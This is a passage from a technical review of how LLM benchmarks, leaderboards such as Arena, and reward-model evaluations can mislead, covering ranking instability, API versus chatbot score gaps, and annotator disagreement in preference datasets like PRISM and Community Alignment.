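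The fixed tests disagree because they measure different abilities, which is a less troubling reason, but the disagreement still affects which variant a developer would choose. On Qwen3 8B, the chat tests together favoured a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while the fixed tests favoured one ten times as high.

The best settings also depended on the preference data. Mahadik and colleagues trained nine variants of each Qwen3 model on Ai2's Dolci preference pairs and another nine on UltraFeedback. For the 8B and 14B models, the best settings for each dataset ranked at or near the bottom on the other. Djuhera and colleagues compared five preference datasets using identical settings, so some of those datasets may have ranked lower because the settings suited them less well.

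Each variant came from a single training run, so some differences in the rankings could be chance.

### Close scores and the choice of questions

A leaderboard can be stable overall and still be unreliable for models with nearly equal scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this by removing half the questions from five benchmarks. They chose which questions to remove in four steps:

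1. They divided the accounts that had published the models into two halves.
2. Using models from one half, they looked for questions on which some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, did better or worse than their overall ability would predict.
3. Among questions of similar subject and difficulty, they kept the half with the smallest family effects, weighted to preserve the original mix.
4. They ranked the models from the other half of the accounts on the remaining questions, then repeated the process with the halves swapped.

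They then looked at pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. For comparison, they repeated the ranking with random sets of questions of the same size and mix:

| Benchmark | Kendall's tau between full and reduced test | Close pairs reversed | Close pairs reversed by random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
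| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

A tau of 0.924 means that fewer than 4% of model pairs changed order. But most pairs are far apart, and the changes were concentrated among the close ones. On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a close pair predicted its order on the reduced test little better than a coin flip.

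Removing questions at random reversed between 11% and 35% of close pairs. On four benchmarks, removing the questions with the largest family effects reversed many more, so those rankings depended on which questions the designers included as well as how many. On WinoGrande, it did not reverse many more, but close pairs there were already unstable under random removal.

Zheng and Yang don't claim that the reduced tests are better, since a model family may do unusually well on a question because of a real strength that their estimate of ability missed. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the results don't show that the full versions favour one developer. With another statistical model of ability, the excess over random removal shrank on the four benchmarks but remained between 7.5 and 23.1 points.

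### How certain a rank is

The uncertainty of a model's rank depends on what one wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, calculated confidence intervals for the ranks of 15 models on MMLU. They used 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings, or 570,000 answers per model.

Suppose that one model beats another by one point on average. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, treating every answer as independent gives a standard error of

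$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{570{,}000}} \approx 0.07$$

and the lead looks overwhelming. But if the lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the 57 subjects are treated as a sample of all possible subjects, the standard error is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{57}} \approx 0.66$$

The same one-point lead is now only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and another set of subjects could easily reverse it.

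Repeating such a test for every pair of models, with a correction for the number of tests, gives each model a rank interval. If two of the 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank could be anywhere from 3rd to 6th.

Neuhof and Benjamini found that the models were clearly separated when each answer counted as a unit. When each subject counted as a unit, many of the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have held fourth place. The wording of the prompt mattered much less. The ranks stayed clear with only 57 of the 100 wordings, so the smaller number of subjects does not explain the overlap.

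Their method can also test for differences large enough to matter. For example, a developer might treat two models as equivalent unless one scores more than two points higher.

### The same model through an API and a chatbot

Developers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly. But most people use a chatbot, which can add hidden instructions and other processing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts through both the API and the chatbot to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks and ran every prompt five times, with memory turned off and a new chat each time.

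API scores were 3.4 points higher on average than chatbot scores. The seven systems also ranked differently, with a mean rank correlation of 0.52 between the API and the chatbots. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test on which scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores were between about 92% and 96%.

Some changes affected models from the same company:

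| Benchmark | System | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API prompts. This made repeated API answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots' answers, but barely changed the accuracy gap between the two. They also varied the sampling and reasoning settings on two benchmarks, but this didn't explain the overall gap either.

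Companies don't disclose exactly which model answers each chatbot prompt, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. Even then, the gap would matter to someone who chose a chatbot based on its API score.

### Choosing and tuning a model for the leaderboard

Agreement with Arena is useful only if Arena's own ranking is a fair standard. Liu and colleagues used it because they had no better standard, but they noted that Arena's data collection is opaque and that it may be biased.

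In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, criticized Arena in more detail. Arena let developers test unreleased models privately, and the paper identified 27 variants that Meta had tested this way before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues argued that a developer who tries many variants and publishes only the best result gets an inflated score. They also argued that large companies received far more of Arena's data, which the companies could use for training. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard without improving its MMLU score.

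Arena disputed the analysis. It said that it published scores only for released models, that its rules allowed any developer to test models privately, and that the simulations behind the criticism wrongly treated a developer's variants as equally good.

Part of the dispute is about luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen variant would remove that advantage. If the variants really differ, the winner's higher rating reflects a real preference among Arena's voters, but its advantage may not carry over to other tests, especially if the developer got it by adjusting tone or formatting.

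Llama 4 Maverick illustrates this second problem. When Meta launched the model in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental chat version, but Meta had released a different version for download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. The released version ranked about 32nd when Arena added it. More votes for the experimental version could not have revealed this difference, because they would not have measured the released version.

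## Whether failures to carry over are errors or differences in preference

A chat model that wins votes on Arena but does worse elsewhere may have a fault that the voters missed, or a manner that other people don't want. Similarly, when a reward model scores badly on a new dataset, it may be wrong by a standard that everyone shares, the labels may be noisy, or the two datasets may record the preferences of people who want different things. Better training data can fix the model's errors and more careful labelling can fix noisy labels, but neither resolves a difference in preferences.

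### How three causes produce the same score

Suppose half of a test's annotators always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one, and that a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. If a reward model picks the shorter answer on a share $s$ of the pairs, its expected accuracy is

$$0.5\,s + 0.5\,(1-s) = 0.5$$

whatever $s$ is. Every annotator is perfectly consistent, yet no single reward model can beat a coin flip.

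A score of 50% could also come from annotators who choose at random, or from a reward model that gets half the pairs wrong when everyone agrees about them. Repeat judgements and extra annotators tell these cases apart:

| Cause of the 50% score | Same person agrees when asked twice | Two people agree | Best possible score for one reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: everyone prefers the same answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
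| Noise: everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Disagreement: two equal, opposed groups | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Real annotators fall somewhere in between. For one pair, let $q$ be the probability that a given person chooses answer A, with mean $\bar q$ across people. If repeat judgements are independent, then

$$\underbrace{1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{agreement with oneself}} - \underbrace{\big(1 - 2\,\bar q(1-\bar q)\big)}_{\text{agreement with others}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

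The difference between how often people agree with themselves when asked the same question twice and how often they agree with each other measures how much their preferences vary. If people are split evenly between two opposite preferences and each follows their own 90% of the time, they agree with themselves 82% of the time and with a random other person 50% of the time.

People can be inconsistent in their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want language models to use stored memories, 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and only 58.6% when their first preference had been slight. Some of them may have switched to "about the same", which was also an option. If there had been only two options, 68% agreement would mean that people's choices matched their settled preferences about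 80% of the time, so even a reward model that predicted one person's settled preferences perfectly would match only about 80% of their choices.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which is more often than these participants agreed with themselves. The tasks were different, so subtracting one rate from the other would be meaningless. A valid comparison requires measuring both rates on the same pairs.

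### How PRISM and Community Alignment record disagreement

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants described their background and values, then chatted with language models about anything they liked, their own values, or something controversial.

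Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then wrote two answers at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidance on what makes an answer good.

The models' ranking depended on who was asked. Mistral 7B, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. The order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. No model was the favourite of American participants more than 45% of the time, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that one model can't satisfy everyone. But participants usually chose among four answers, so an average model would win about 25% of the time. Compared with that, 45% suggests a good deal of agreement.

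Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that PRISM's answers are too similar to reveal some of the ways people differ. For their own dataset, Community Alignment, 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best answer from sets of four generated by one Llama model. In each opening set, three answers came from a single request for answers with diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least 10 people judged the same answers.

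In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same countries chose between answers that ranged from traditional to secular, or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models were mostly secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

That figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out cases where participants chose an ordinary Llama answer. Each person also made few relevant choices, about seven on each scale if the prompts were evenly divided. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone choosing at random among the three curated answers would average below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time, so some of the apparent variety is noise.

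An experiment on training data supports their argument more strongly. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge relabel PRISM by one value at a time, for example always choosing the more traditional answer. Models fine-tuned on the original answers beat the untuned model in only about half of the comparisons judged by the same value. The win rates rose to roughly 70 to 90% when the fine-tuning data instead used deliberately varied answers that one model wrote to the same prompts.

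Labels can record a preference about a quality only if the answers being compared differ in that quality. High agreement on an ordinary preference dataset is therefore weak evidence that people want the same things. But if the answers rarely differ in the values they express, disagreement about values can't explain many of a reward model's mistakes on that dataset, though disagreement about length or tone still could.

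### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 small reward models on PRISM and 25 on the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they left each annotator's data out of five models. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability of the human choice under models trained on the pair, minus the average under models not trained on it. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

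Accuracy was about 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues found three patterns in what the models had memorised:

- Pairs with a strong human preference were memorised more than close ones, although a general rule should be enough for the easy cases. On PRISM, the training loss itself demanded wider score gaps for strong preferences, which could explain part of this. The pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not.
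- Features of how each dataset was made had a large effect. On PRISM, the reward models relied on which language model had written an answer. On Community Alignment, they had trouble predicting the choices of less educated annotators, nearly all of whom came from a second round of recruitment.
- On new pairs, the reward models relied too much on length and on whether the answer complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as a very short answer that someone preferred.

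Preferring longer answers regardless of the prompt is an error, and so is relying on a familiar model's style when a new model's answers may not have it. The recruitment effect is harder to classify, because the second group may have wanted different things. On PRISM, pairs with opinionated answers on political topics were only moderately predictable, even when those pairs were in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues tentatively attribute this to disagreement between users.

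These are associations, so they don't prove what caused a particular score. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, although a smaller experiment on PRISM with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

### When the prompt states the preference

RMGAP removes much of the ambiguity by putting the preference in the prompt. Zhou and Li used seven language models to write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, varying formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each of which has five levels. The target styles of any two answers differ by at least eight levels in total, such as four in formality and four in conciseness.

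A language model then read the four answers and rewrote the prompt four times, so that each version called for a different answer. Two rewordings of each version bring the total to 12 prompts per set of answers. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward-model configurations, including general language models with different judging prompts:

| Model | Right answer chosen from four | Pairwise accuracy | Same ranking under all three wordings |
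|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, asked for a ranking | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.62% | 67.99% | 52.45% |

The best model scores well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it still misses the requested style in half the cases. A ranking that changes when only the wording changes is also an error, since the stated preference is the same.

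The Qwen-based Skywork model beat the Llama-based one here, although it had scored lower on all seven general tests. The ability to follow a request for a particular style therefore seems to be partly separate from what those tests measure.

A reward model that fails an RMGAP item isn't necessarily wrong, because some prompts may suit two answers equally well. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers and did most of the checking, and Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the sets by hand. They didn't test whether a higher RMGAP score leads to a better language model.

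### When the preference belongs to one person

In Personalized RewardBench, the prompt doesn't state the user's preference, and only the chosen answer is meant to cover the points the user wanted. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers.

Without information about the user, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly on 72 to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. When Ma and colleagues gave it the user's profile and list of points, it chose correctly on 98 to 99%. Nearly all of its earlier mistakes therefore came from not knowing what the user wanted.

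This doesn't quite show that users disagree, because each question has only one user, and others might have wanted the same points. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, while the chosen ones averaged 4.9 to 5.0. So Ma and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user.

They also tested whether the benchmark predicts downstream results. They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a very small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B. A larger Qwen model then marked the answers against each user's list. The ranks were:

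| Reward model | Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rho between the benchmark and the downstream results is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two alternative tests, built from the personal preferences in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, had lower correlations. Both were 0.09 for best-of-16, and they were 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

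With six reward models, rho must reach about 0.89 to differ clearly from zero, so none of these tests has been shown to predict downstream results. Leaving out just one model, the smallest InternLM2, would raise the new benchmark's correlations to 0.7 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy score is precise because it comes from hundreds of pairs, but more pairs can't make up for having so few reward models.

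The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the downstream judge used the same lists that had shaped the benchmark's answer pairs. PPO ran without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and two of the six policies ended up worse than it. Better-controlled training might give a different ranking.

### Where people share a standard

Supporters of the general-quality view can reply that tests should concentrate on correctness, instruction following and safety, where taste matters less. For example, a wrong sum is wrong for every user, even if some users like how it is presented. Most of RewardBench 2 follows this reasoning.

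PRISM's survey gives this reply some support, because participants agreed much more closely on how important the more objective qualities are. They rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of an AI reflecting their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

People who share standards can still disagree about trade-offs. Two people who both value accuracy may differ on whether a minor qualification is worth another paragraph. Safety leaves more room for disagreement than arithmetic does, which is why RewardBench 2 omits some kinds of request. The argument that people share standards works well for the qualities such tests measure, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring reward model will suit people in other respects.

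### Separating the causes

Model errors must account for most failures on tests with checkable answers, such as RM-Bench's hard pairs, where reward models often choose a wrong answer because of its style. On tests scored against human votes, noise in the votes limits the achievable score, but it can't easily explain why a reward model does worse than one trained on the test's own dataset. Independent label errors reduce both models' advantage over guessing by the same proportion. In Nikulkov's experiment, reward models trained on other datasets had only 36 to 77% of the advantage of the model trained on the test's own dataset, so most of the loss must come from model errors or different standards.

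Existing results can't show how much of the failure to carry over comes from errors and how much from differences in preference. For instance, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF used different judges and gave them different instructions.

A better experiment would have the same people judge pairs from both datasets under the same instructions, then judge some of them again a few days later. Suppose a reward model trained on group 1's labels for dataset A scores 60% on dataset B, which group 2 labelled. Group 1 now labels B as well:

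| Who labels dataset B | Result if error is the main cause | Result if disagreement is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Group 1 | 61% | 72% |

The repeat judgements would show how much of the remaining shortfall is noise. If members of group 1 agree with themselves 68% of the time and their labels are equally reliable on every pair, about 80% of the labels match their settled preferences. An observed accuracy of 72% then corresponds to a true accuracy of

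$$0.5 + \frac{0.72 - 0.5}{2 \times 0.8 - 1} \approx 0.87$$

Community Alignment already has one part of this design, because many people judged the same answers. But when 10 people split evenly between two answers, they may belong to two groups with firm preferences, or they may all be unsure. Asking the same people to judge the answers again would show which explanation is right.

If the cause is error, the next step is to find out whether the reward model fails to detect the quality in question or detects it but gives it the wrong weight. The classifiers that Huo and colleagues train on a reward model's internal state could help. For RM-Gemma-2B, they scored 74.5% on correctness but only 54.5% on harmlessness. UltraRM-13B had the same harmlessness score, which suggests that both classifiers gave the more common label every time. If a reward model's internal state barely represents harmlessness,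 giving it a different weight would help little.
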